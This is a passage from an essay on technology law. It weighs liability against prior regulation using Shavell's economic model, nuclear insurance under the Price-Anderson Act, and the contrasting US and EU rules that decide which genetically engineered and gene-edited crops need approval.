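The two systems are closer in how well they enforce their rules than their designs would suggest. Ofcom can act before anyone is injured, but most of its first fines were tiny compared with the sums that American states won from Meta using old consumer protection law. Few private victims could have managed the states' case, which took nearly three years to settle and relied on internal documents that a whistleblower had revealed in 2021.

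The strongest argument for Section 230 is that it made starting a service that anyone could post to cheap, and the British cycling forum shows how a broader duty can threaten services that do little harm. A narrower law that protected moderation but kept some duty for services that knew about a serious harm would probably have provided most of that benefit. Congress chose the broader wording, or at least did not correct the courts when they read it broadly, and it set no date for reviewing the choice. By the time the drawbacks were obvious, some of the richest companies in the world had a stake in keeping the immunity.

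## Is liability after the harm enough?

A government can keep an old duty in force and apply it to the right company, and the company may still take too little care. If the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't make the company careful enough, the government needs some control that applies before harm occurs.

In his influential paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation.

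He first asks who knows more about the risk. A company usually understands its own activity better than an official does, and the threat of a lawsuit lets it use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. But officials may know more when understanding a risk takes research that no single factory would pay for, such as finding out whether a chemical causes cancer. Some critics also say that liability discourages AI firms from studying their risks at all.

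He then asks whether the company could pay for the harm, and whether anyone would sue it. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. It may also escape a lawsuit if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, as harm from pollution often is.

Finally, the two systems differ in what they cost to run. Courts cost money only when somebody sues, while inspectors need salaries even in a year without accidents. But lawsuits are expensive, and by some estimates the American liability system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

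Shavell thought governments had broadly made the right choice between liability and regulation. They left ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment. The fallen electric wire, whose harm is easy to trace, fits his account.

### A precaution that a rational firm refuses

Suppose a firm's activity has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm, and the firm could cut that chance to 0.5 percent by spending $500 million a year. The expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, would fall from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile for society.

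Now suppose the firm is worth $20 billion and is strictly liable for any harm it causes. A disaster would cost it $20 billion, because that is all it has. The precaution would save it only $100 million a year, by reducing its expected liability from $200 million to $100 million. If half of such harms never led to a judgment, the saving would be $50 million. So the firm declines to spend the $500 million, even if its managers understand the risk perfectly.

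Shavell gave the general formula in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm chooses the amount to spend on care, *x*, that minimises its total expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *q* is the chance that the firm has to answer for it in court, *h* is the harm, *y* is what the firm owns, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of *h* and *y*. Society wants the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h* instead. The two formulas match only if the firm is certain to have to answer for the accident in court and can pay for all the harm.

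In the example, the precaution lowers the probability of harm by 0.005, so the firm must have $100 billion at stake for the precaution to save it an expected $500 million. If only half of such harms lead to a judgment, the firm must have $200 billion at stake, which is the full harm.

Negligence can give a stronger incentive than strict liability here, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If judges were certain to count this precaution as part of reasonable care, spending $500 million on it would remove the firm's entire liability, compared with only half under strict liability. The firm would therefore have reason to take the precaution with half as much at stake.

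| Liability rule | Funds needed if every harm leads to a judgment | Funds needed if half do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Negligence, if courts would require the precaution | $50 billion | $100 billion |

The $20 billion firm falls well short in every case. Courts could double the damages to make up for harms that never lead to a judgment, but this would not help when a single award would already bankrupt the firm.

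Real firms have other reasons to be careful. They would lose customers if they caused harm, and their managers might fear prison or not want to hurt anyone. These motives could close some of the gap, but a legislature would be taking a chance if it relied on them to make up for the missing $400 million or more.

### What a regulator would have to know

A regulator could order the firm to take the precaution, and the order would work no matter how little the firm owned. But the regulator would need to know which firms should receive the order. A second firm might look the same from outside but be able to cause only $20 billion of harm. Each year, the precaution would cost this firm $500 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, a waste of $400 million.

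If the regulator cannot tell the two firms apart and orders both to comply, society gains $500 million from the first firm and loses $400 million on the second, for a net gain of $100 million a year. If there were two firms like the second for every one like the first, the order would lose $300 million a year, and relying on liability would be better.

The same result holds more generally in Shavell's model. Regulation tends to do better when firms are likely to avoid being sued or unable to pay damages, or when they are so similar that one standard suits nearly all of them. Liability does better when firms differ a lot and can pay for the harm they cause.

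He also found that using both regulation and liability is often best. The regulator can set a fairly modest minimum, and liability then gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it. American car safety law works roughly this way. But if firms have too little to lose from lawsuits, none of them will do more than the minimum, and the regulator has to set the standard as though liability did not exist.

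### What compulsory insurance would change

Governments could also make firms buy insurance for harm they could not pay for themselves. In the example, full cover would cost at least $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. If the insurer could check whether the firm had taken the precaution and set the premium accordingly, the firm would spend $500 million on the precaution to save $1 billion in premiums.

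The law would have to require the firm to buy the insurance. Without insurance, the firm's expected liability is only $200 million a year, so it would not choose to pay $2 billion for cover that mostly protects other people. This requirement might also drive some firms out of business. That is reasonable if a firm's activity is worth less than the harm it risks, but not if the insurer has greatly overestimated the danger.

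An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that insurers can regulate conduct better than governments do, because they have more information and must compete for customers. Insurers did something like this for electric wiring. But if an insurer cannot observe a firm's precautions, compulsory cover makes things worse, because the firm pays the same premium whether or not it is careful and no longer has even its own $20 billion at risk. The scheme also depends on someone being willing to sell $200 billion of insurance.

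### Dickinson's case for general law

The example shows that liability can fail, but regulation can fail too. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that regulation usually fails. He wants legislators to rely on general duties such as negligence, fraud and products liability, and to let new technology go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm.

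Part of Dickinson's case is that old duties cover more than people think, including defamation by a machine. In 1983 a Georgia court dealt with a telephone directory that had printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The publisher could be liable for the mistake whether a person or a machine had made it. Dickinson contrasts such cases with detailed statutes such as New York's on seats for lift operators.

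The first of Dickinson's four remaining premises is that regulators cannot know enough to write good rules. He takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that much of it is never written down. A legislature writing rules for driverless cars would have to understand the cars' sensors, local roads, weather and how much risk people in each place will accept. Dickinson observes that researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people, after at least a century of interest in the question. He doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI.

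This is a good argument against rules that try to set the ideal level of care for everyone, but a weaker one against rules that set a minimum. An official who knew only that the harm in the example would exceed $100 billion could tell that the precaution was worth requiring. Governments can also learn more by requiring firms to test and report.

Judges also have a knowledge problem. In a negligence case, a court has to work out what a reasonable firm would have done, which is much the same question a regulator faces. Only strict liability avoids this problem, because the court then needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Hayek's point also has less force when the people with the knowledge do not bear the consequences. The managers of the $20 billion firm may know everything about the risk and still ignore nine-tenths of the damage.

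The second premise is that large companies capture the rules. They care about a law that affects their business far more than any single voter does, and officials depend on the industry for technical advice. In such cases, Dickinson writes, the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". His example is California's 2018 privacy law, which the legislature rushed through to head off a ballot initiative funded by a rich property developer. Lobbyists softened the text, and small firms faced proportionately higher costs than large ones.

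His own example is milder, because he accepts that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. Capture is a serious risk, as Samuel Insull's contentment with the electricity commissions suggests, but companies can also lobby to weaken general law, for example by asking for immunity from lawsuits or a limit on damages. A large defendant can also shape case law by settling the cases it expects to lose and appealing the ones it might win. Dickinson warns against comparing an imperfect present with an ideal regulator, and the same warning applies to treating courts as ideal when comparing them with a captured regulator.

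### Selective enforcement and the hacking law

The third premise is that officials will enforce new rules selectively. Agencies can't pursue every breach, so they may target their political enemies or whoever will produce the best headlines. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one.

Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to deal with hackers. The Act made it a crime to get into certain computers, at the time mostly sensitive government and financial systems, without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". By 1996 Congress had also let private parties sue under the Act, and that year it extended the Act to any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which came to include practically everything connected to the internet.

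As computers and smartphones became common, the same wording came to cover much ordinary behaviour. Many employers banned private use of work computers, so on a broad reading of the Act, an employee who checked personal email at work exceeded authorised access and committed a federal crime. Companies used the Act against departing employees and business rivals, and prosecutors could threaten charges against almost anyone who had used a computer in an objectionable way.

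Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about the broad reading. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The case concerned a police officer who had looked up a number plate in a police database for an improper reason. The Court held, six to three, that because he was entitled to use the database, he had not exceeded his access by using it for the wrong purpose. The majority noted that the government's reading could make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile in breach of the website's terms.

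The Act shows that growing capabilities can overtake a bespoke law, and people lived with the uncertainty for decades. But it is weak evidence for general law, because the trouble came from a vague phrase that judges had to interpret case by case, which is how Dickinson would like most law to develop. The older law of property might not have given a better answer either. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, compared the Act to the long-standing rule against using someone's property beyond the purpose the owner agreed to. On that view, the old duty supported the broad reading.

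The Act also gave officials unusual discretion, because it could make criminals of millions of people and left prosecutors to choose which of them to charge. Requiring every firm in a small industry to hold a licence leaves less room for favouritism, though an official can still delay one firm's application. Private lawsuits are selective too, because lawyers who are paid from the winnings look for badly injured clients and defendants with money, and tend to neglect small injuries to many people.

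Dickinson's fourth premise is that rules ossify. American agencies must complete so many studies and reviews before changing a rule, and face so many legal challenges afterwards, that they often keep the old one or issue informal guidance. The car safety agency's retreat from safety standards to recalls in the 1970s supports him. He thinks courts applying broad legal standards will usually respond faster.

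They sometimes do, but judges kept the privity rule for decades after it had stopped making sense for manufactured goods. A legislature can also write a broad standard into a new regime, or give the regime an expiry date. Dickinson shows why a legislature should avoid detailed rules that are hard to change, but not why it should avoid prior control altogether.

### Harms that courts never see

All four premises concern the faults of regulation. Dickinson also needs to show that liability works, and his argument for that is less complete. He says the law should respond after an injury, because people judge better when they know what the problem is. That is sensible for harms that start small and happen often, because the first few victims sue, courts decide what care is reasonable, and other companies learn from the result.

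People cannot learn from rare disasters in this way. A firm with a 1 percent annual chance of causing one has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. During that time it may look safe, and no court has a reason to examine it. People usually cannot sue over a near miss, because negligence requires an injury. But a regulator can require firms to report near misses and act on them.

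Victims also have to prove their case, which Dickinson acknowledges is difficult when nobody can say whether the software, its training data or a human supervisor was at fault. Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the kind of accident. In 2013, a federal judge allowed claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars to proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug. Legislatures or courts could also impose strict liability. Failing that, Dickinson accepts that a victim who cannot prove a wrong has no claim, and suggests that people insure themselves.

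These remedies would help with proof, but they would not give the firm more money to pay damages. Victims who rely on their own insurance may get compensation, but that gives the firm no extra reason to be careful. Insurers may also refuse to cover the worst disasters. For example, every property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

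### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States never relied on lawsuits alone to make reactors safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors only with a federal licence. Officials could therefore examine a design before anyone built it, inspect the plant and shut it down. Companies still worried about being sued after an accident, and they could not buy enough insurance.

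Insurers do best when many customers face small, unrelated risks and past claims show how often each kind of loss occurs. In the 1950s, commercial reactors had almost no claims record, there were very few of them to share the cost, and a single accident could produce claims from an entire region. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Even after pooling the risk, insurers offered only about $60 million of cover.

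Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the Act limited total liability for an accident to the sum of the two. People living near planned reactors had challenged the limit. The Court upheld it, partly because unlimited liability is worth little to victims if the company responsible cannot pay.

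From 1975 Congress replaced most of the government's promise with money from the industry. The statute, in the U.S. Code (2018), requires owners of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as private companies will sell and also to join a shared plan, under which most of the payment falls due only after a serious accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this plan as self-insurance by the industry, with an equal charge for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors, gave these terms in July 2025:

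| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers, funded by annual premiums | $500 million per site |
| Charges after an accident | All reactor owners in the plan | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that more may be needed | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
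| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

The first three total a little over $16 billion. The private insurance is fairly cheap, averaging about $1.1 million a year for a single-reactor site.

The arrangement worked well in its one serious American test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, some of whom returned what they did not spend, and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. The insurers had $140 million available, and claims and legal costs eventually reached about $71 million. But the last lawsuit did not end until 2003, and the accident was too small to show how the arrangement would handle a catastrophe.

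### Does the cap subsidise risk?

Critics object that the Act gives reactor owners free protection against the worst accidents. If an accident did $200 billion of harm, the owners would together pay about $16 billion, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the other $184 billion. That protection makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is and may lead companies to build more reactors than they would if they had to pay for the whole risk.

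The effect on care is even larger, because insurers pay the first $500 million and the owner is then charged at most about $166 million per reactor, the same as every other owner. Even if the chance of disaster were as high as in the worked example, halving it would save an owner with one reactor less than $1 million a year in these charges. Insurers could charge careful owners lower premiums, but the premiums are too small for the savings to justify a very expensive precaution. Only one pool writes this insurance, so the competition that the Cato Institute article relies on is largely missing.

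Owners do have other reasons to avoid an accident, since it could destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators began requiring property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, so that owners could afford to stabilise and clean up a damaged plant. Because all owners pay when one has an accident, each has some reason to worry about the others' safety. But the system depends heavily on licensing and inspection to prevent the worst harm to the public.

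The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, says it makes money readily available, lets a single federal court hear the claims and costs taxpayers very little. The first two are advantages over suing a bankrupt company. The low cost so far is weaker evidence for the Act, because no accident has come near the limit. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone for the 2011 Fukushima disaster would reach 7.9 trillion yen, or close to $70 billion, more than four times what the American arrangement would provide.

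The subsidy is still smaller than the uncovered harm suggests. If Congress removed the cap, victims could collect some more money but far less than full compensation, because an owner worth $30 billion could not pay $184 billion. If Congress also abolished the shared fund, victims could end up with less than they would now. Nobody can value the subsidy exactly, because it depends on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened.

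Licensing has drawbacks too. American companies ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. Critics blame slow and changeable regulation, while others point to high interest rates, weak growth in demand and poor management of construction. All of these probably contributed. If new reactors would have replaced coal plants, too much caution about nuclear accidents may have caused more deaths from coal smoke, most of which plant owners do not pay for.

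Congress did at least make itself reconsider the bargain by always giving the Act an expiry date. The Act also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or change it, covering the state of the industry, knowledge of reactor safety and the availability of private insurance. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065. The American Nuclear Society had called for extensions of at least twenty years.

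## What should trigger new rules? Biotechnology

A government that wants some control before harm occurs has to say which products need approval. This is harder for genetic engineering than it was for nuclear power, because reactors are easy to identify. A seed company can alter a plant in thousands of ways, most of them harmless, and the result may look the same as an unaltered plant.

The United States and Europe faced this problem at about the same time and chose opposite triggers. American officials kept their existing statutes and promised to judge each product by what it was, such as a food, a pesticide or a possible pest, which lawyers call a product trigger. European legislators used a process trigger, writing new law for anything made by genetic modification. The comparison is one of the closest things to an experiment in the history of technology law, though the two places differed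 in much besides their laws.

### Asilomar and the funded laboratories

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer, and in 1974 a committee of leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments. According to the committee's chairman, whom Vermeer quotes, all university and company laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists. They agreed that the research should resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

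The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines ruled out some experiments and required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria for others. An institution that broke them could lose its grants. Companies without grants had no legal duty to follow them, but many did. Congress considered bills to cover everyone but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within its limits.

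Federal funding therefore triggered the rules, even though it is unrelated to how dangerous an experiment is. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the University of California from spraying a field with bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost, because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. His order did not apply to a company planning a similar trial with its own money.

### Three agencies and no new statute

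Companies were by then ready to sell engineered products, and in 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework divided products among three agencies under laws they already had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), and it created no new statute or regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covered food and animal feed, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered pesticides, including plants engineered to produce their own, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) covered risks to plants. The agencies were to evaluate products by their characteristics and risks rather than by how they were made.

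USDA found this hard to do. A 1957 statute gave its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) power over "plant pests", but crops such as maize are not pests. In 1987 APHIS solved the problem by treating an engineered plant as a possible pest if the developer had used a pest to create it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024), this covered most engineered plants at the time, because the usual technique relied on plant-pest material. Engineers often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA into them. They removed the tumour-causing genes and used the bacterium to deliver other genes.

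So the American trigger also depended on process, despite what the Framework said. A maize plant with a harmless piece of bacterial DNA was regulated, while a vigorous new weed bred conventionally was not. The link to plant pests gave APHIS legal authority, but it was a poor measure of danger.

### Genetic modification as the trigger in Europe

The European Community adopted a directive on releasing genetically modified organisms in 1990, and the EU replaced it with a stricter one in 2001. Both covered any organism, except humans, with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. Nobody could plant or sell such an organism without approval.

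The 2001 directive made an exception for mutagenesis, which means causing mutations. Since the middle of the twentieth century, breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to produce random mutations, then kept the few useful plants. These plants were legally genetically modified, but legislators exempted them because the methods had a long record of safe use.

A process trigger is simple to apply because a developer always knows how it made a plant. It also does not depend on which species supplied the DNA. However, it puts harmless and worrying changes through the same procedure.

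### One plant through both systems

Suppose a company develops an oilseed rape plant that survives a common herbicide, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The company uses *Agrobacterium* to insert a bacterial gene for tolerance.

In the United States, a company developing genetically modified oilseed rape needs a permit from APHIS before planting a field trial, though for some plants it only has to notify the agency. To sell the seed freely, the company then petitions for "nonregulated status" and has to show that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than ordinary oilseed rape. If APHIS decides that the plant is not a pest, it must grant the petition, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agency then has no authority to keep regulating the plant.

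APHIS is deciding only whether the crop is a plant pest here. Farmers who spray the same herbicide every year encourage weeds that can survive it, but this does not make the crop a plant pest. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2013 in a case about herbicide-tolerant alfalfa. The other agencies cover some of what APHIS leaves out. The EPA decides whether farmers may spray the herbicide on the crop, and the FDA offers developers a voluntary consultation on food safety.

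In Europe, the same company has to submit a full risk assessment, including effects on wildlife and farming practices. The European Food Safety Authority reviews it, national governments vote, and the European Commission decides if they cannot agree. Approved crops need labels, records that trace them through the food chain, and monitoring. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban cultivation of an EU-approved crop.

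The company could instead make the plant by gene editing, using a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, to change a few letters of a gene the plant already has. The farmer would spray the same herbicide, and the same resistant weeds might appear, but the finished plant would contain no material from a plant pest.

### The bluegrass decision

APHIS had already shown how it would treat such a plant. In September 2010 the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro asked the agency to confirm that its rules did not cover a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the herbicide glyphosate. APHIS agreed in *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011). The tolerance gene came from thale cress, and other DNA came from rice and maize. None of these is a plant pest, nor is bluegrass, and Scotts had not used a pest to insert the DNA. APHIS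 therefore had "no reason to believe" that the grass was a plant pest.

Scotts had inserted a gene from another species into the bluegrass, as developers had done with many of the crops that APHIS had regulated since 1987. The agency had no authority over the bluegrass under its rules only because Scotts had avoided certain ingredients. It even more clearly had no authority over an edited plant with no foreign DNA.

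Scotts knew from experience that the source of a plant's added DNA mattered. It had earlier helped develop a glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass for golf courses that did contain plant-pest DNA. That grass escaped from trials in Oregon, Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007, and APHIS did not clear the grass for sale until 2017. For the bluegrass, Scotts had an answer from APHIS in under ten months and never needed a trial permit.

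APHIS could also regulate "noxious weeds", which the Plant Protection Act of 2000 defines broadly enough to include plants that damage the environment. But APHIS (2011) rejected a petition to regulate the bluegrass as a noxious weed. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, predicted that most engineered organisms would get "a free regulatory pass", according to The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*.

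Scotts used the decision again, citing the bluegrass when it announced trials of two more engineered lawn grasses in *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality St. Augustinegrass* (Scotts Miracle-Gro, 2012) and *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality Tall Fescue* (Shank, 2013). In both letters, the company told the agency what it was going to do and did not ask for approval.

### Why Europe caught the edited plant

It was initially unclear whether the EU's 2001 directive applied to the edited plant, because editing causes mutations and the directive exempted mutagenesis. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several other groups wanted France to restrict herbicide-tolerant varieties made with newer methods of mutagenesis, and a French court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exemption covered those methods.

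In July 2018 the Court ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Plants made by techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 needed approval. The Court thought the newer methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would defeat the directive's precautionary purpose.

Under the ruling, a breeder could use chemicals to cause thousands of random mutations in a plant, find one that gave herbicide tolerance, and sell the seed without the approval required for genetically modified plants. A breeder who made the same mutation deliberately, and changed almost nothing else, needed years of tests. The Court's reading of the text was reasonable, and caution about an unfamiliar method is defensible when the method makes changes much faster, but the ruling made the trigger for regulation depend on a technique's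 age.

The ruling was also hard to enforce. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for some edited plants, partly because laboratories often cannot tell an edit from a natural mutation. In 2020, Greenpeace and other campaigners announced a test for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape from Cibus, an American company that had promoted it as gene-edited. Cibus replied that the mutation had arisen by chance in cells grown in a laboratory. The test could not show how the mutation it detected had arisen.

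### A salmon as an animal drug

The American approach could also be very strict when a product happened to fall into a tightly regulated category. In 1989 researchers in Canada gave Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species and a genetic switch from an eel-like fish, which made them reach market size in about half the usual time. AquaBounty, the company that developed the salmon, opened its file with the FDA in 1995.

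No American statute covered engineered animals. But the legal definition of a drug includes articles intended to change the structure or function of an animal's body, and the FDA decided that the inserted DNA met this definition. It did not formally set out this policy until January 2009. It approved AquaBounty's engineered salmon in November 2015, on the condition that the company raise sterile females in tanks on land. A dispute in Congress over labelling then kept the fish out of the country until 2019, and American sales began in 2021.

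Drug law gave the FDA real power, including a compulsory review before sale. It worked fairly well for assessing the food and the health of the fish, but much less well for the main environmental worry, that the fish might escape into rivers with wild salmon. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not properly assessed what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves, though he left the approval in place while the agency did more work.

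A developer of an engineered tomato could consult the FDA voluntarily, while AquaBounty waited twenty years for approval of its engineered salmon. The difference came more from old definitions than from a judgment that salmon were much more dangerous. AquaBounty stopped farming fish in December 2024. The delay must have hurt the company, but so did the cost of its farms and many shops' refusal to stock the salmon.

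### The American rule of 2020

APHIS had known for years that the trigger for its rules was becoming outdated. It announced in 2004 that it might revise the rules and use its power over noxious weeds. USDA's inspector general pressed it to do so in 2005, and Congress ordered tighter controls on records and accidental releases in 2008, after engineered genes had spread into other crops. APHIS proposed new rules that year, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed new rules again in January 2017, admitting that looking only at pest risk "is not sufficient to properly identify all risks", but withdrew them ten months later.

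APHIS took a different direction in its final rule of May 2020, which based regulation on a plant's new trait and how it worked instead of on whether the developer had used plant-pest DNA. This widened the rules in one respect, since a plant like the bluegrass could now need a review if its trait was unfamiliar. But APHIS exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and let developers decide whether a plant qualified. It also left out the noxious-weed power. Reviews averaged about 41 days.

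Farming and consumer groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California annulled the rule. The National Law Review reports that he found it arbitrary for APHIS to leave out its noxious-weed authority and to adopt the exemptions for conventional breeding. He rejected the claims that the agency had unlawfully delegated power to developers and ignored the 2008 instructions from Congress. The annulment was not retroactive, so plants APHIS had already confirmed as exempt kept that status. But the agency dropped the exemptions for conventional breeding that month, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

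After a court vacated its 2020 rule, APHIS returned to its older regulations and restarted its former procedures between January and March 2025 (*Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). The 1987 trigger applied again, and a gene-edited plant could once more fall outside it.

The same trigger still covered plants for reasons unrelated to their risks. In August 2026 APHIS cleared an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that killed billions of the trees in the twentieth century (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). It had first asked for comments on the tree in 2020, though part of the delay was the fault of the developers, who discovered in 2023 that they had been testing the wrong line. A forest tree meant to spread in the wild is a good candidate for careful review, but APHIS had authority over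 this one because its developers had used *Agrobacterium*. They might have avoided review altogether by using a gene gun and different DNA.

USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), published in May, asked whether the department should keep separate rules for engineered organisms or use its general rules on plant pests instead. It said that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks. A reply on the Weed Science Society of America (WSSA) website, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), advised against moving engineered organisms to the general rules until officials had a transparent, scientific way to apply them. Meanwhile, the old process continued, and in November APHIS announced a new petition for an engineered maize, according to Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment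 on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*.

### Europe's law of 2026

The EU changed its trigger through legislation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which became law in June. It covers plants whose developers have made targeted mutations or inserted genes available to conventional breeders. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with remain under the old law.

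The new regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 plants are those that nature or conventional breeding could have produced, and the law will treat them almost like conventional plants. To qualify through targeted mutation, a plant must meet these limits:

- Each substitution or insertion can involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, though a deletion can be any length.
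- A developer can make at most three such changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein.
- The plant can have at most 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes, which works out at 40 for a plant with two sets and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

Everything else goes into category 2 and still needs approval, though officials can adapt the risk assessment to the plant. Category 2 also includes any plant that its developer intended to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that Parliament had asked for this. The edited oilseed rape would therefore still need approval, while the same plant with an equally small edit for drought tolerance would not.

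The regulation's stated reason for the herbicide exclusion is the risk of resistant weeds and heavier spraying, "regardless of the breeding technique". The concern is sensible, but legislators did not apply it fully. A plant with the same tolerance from chemical mutagenesis still needs no such approval, so the trigger depends partly on process.

Category 1 plants still face some special rules. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), authorities must confirm the plants' status before release, seed bags need labels, and organic farmers may not use the plants. The law took effect on July 16, 2026, but the European Commission says most of it will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules while officials write the detailed procedures.

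The table compares how different plants fare. The American columns cover only APHIS's rules on engineered plants.

| Plant | US rules of 1987, now restored | US rule of 2020 | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide tolerance from a bacterial gene, inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Permit or notification, then a petition | Review, unless APHIS had cleared the same kind of plant and trait | Full approval | Full approval |
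| Herbicide tolerance from another plant's gene, with no pest material | Not covered | Review, with the same exception | Full approval | Full approval |
| Herbicide tolerance from a small edit | Not covered | Exempt if breeding could have produced it | Full approval | Approval with an adapted assessment |
| Drought tolerance from a small edit | Not covered | Exempt if breeding could have produced it | Full approval | Confirmation of category 1 status |

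The American rule of 2020 and the European law of 2026 rest on much the same idea, that a plant should not need approval if a breeder could have produced it anyway. The American rule lasted four and a half years because an agency adopted it under an old statute and a judge found the agency's reasoning inadequate. European legislators could enact the idea directly, but ten years will still have passed between the Court's ruling and the new rules taking effect.

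### What farmers grew and what went wrong

American farmers adopted engineered crops quickly after 1996, and more than 90 percent of the country's maize, soya beans and cotton is now engineered. APHIS has cleared well over 100 engineered plants. European farmers can in practice grow only one, an insect-resistant maize that regulators approved in 1998. It has never covered much more than 150,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain and Portugal.

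Delays were longer in Europe. The EU approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later found that the EU had caused undue delay. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow another insect-resistant maize and was still waiting in 2013, when an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) say in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that compliance often raises development costs to several tens of millions of euros, which only large companies can afford. They favour gene editing, but few people on either side of the debate dispute that approval is expensive.

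The gap is smaller than one might expect for edited plants. Regnault-Roger and colleagues count about ten varieties approved for sale in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines, compared with more than 1,000 published studies. Turning a laboratory plant into a crop that farmers want takes years, even where approval is easy.

Nobody has shown that approved engineered food has made people ill. In 2016 the US National Academies compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, allergies and other conditions in North America with those in Western Europe, where people had eaten much less engineered food. They found no pattern that engineered food would explain. Such a comparison would probably detect a large effect but could miss a small one.

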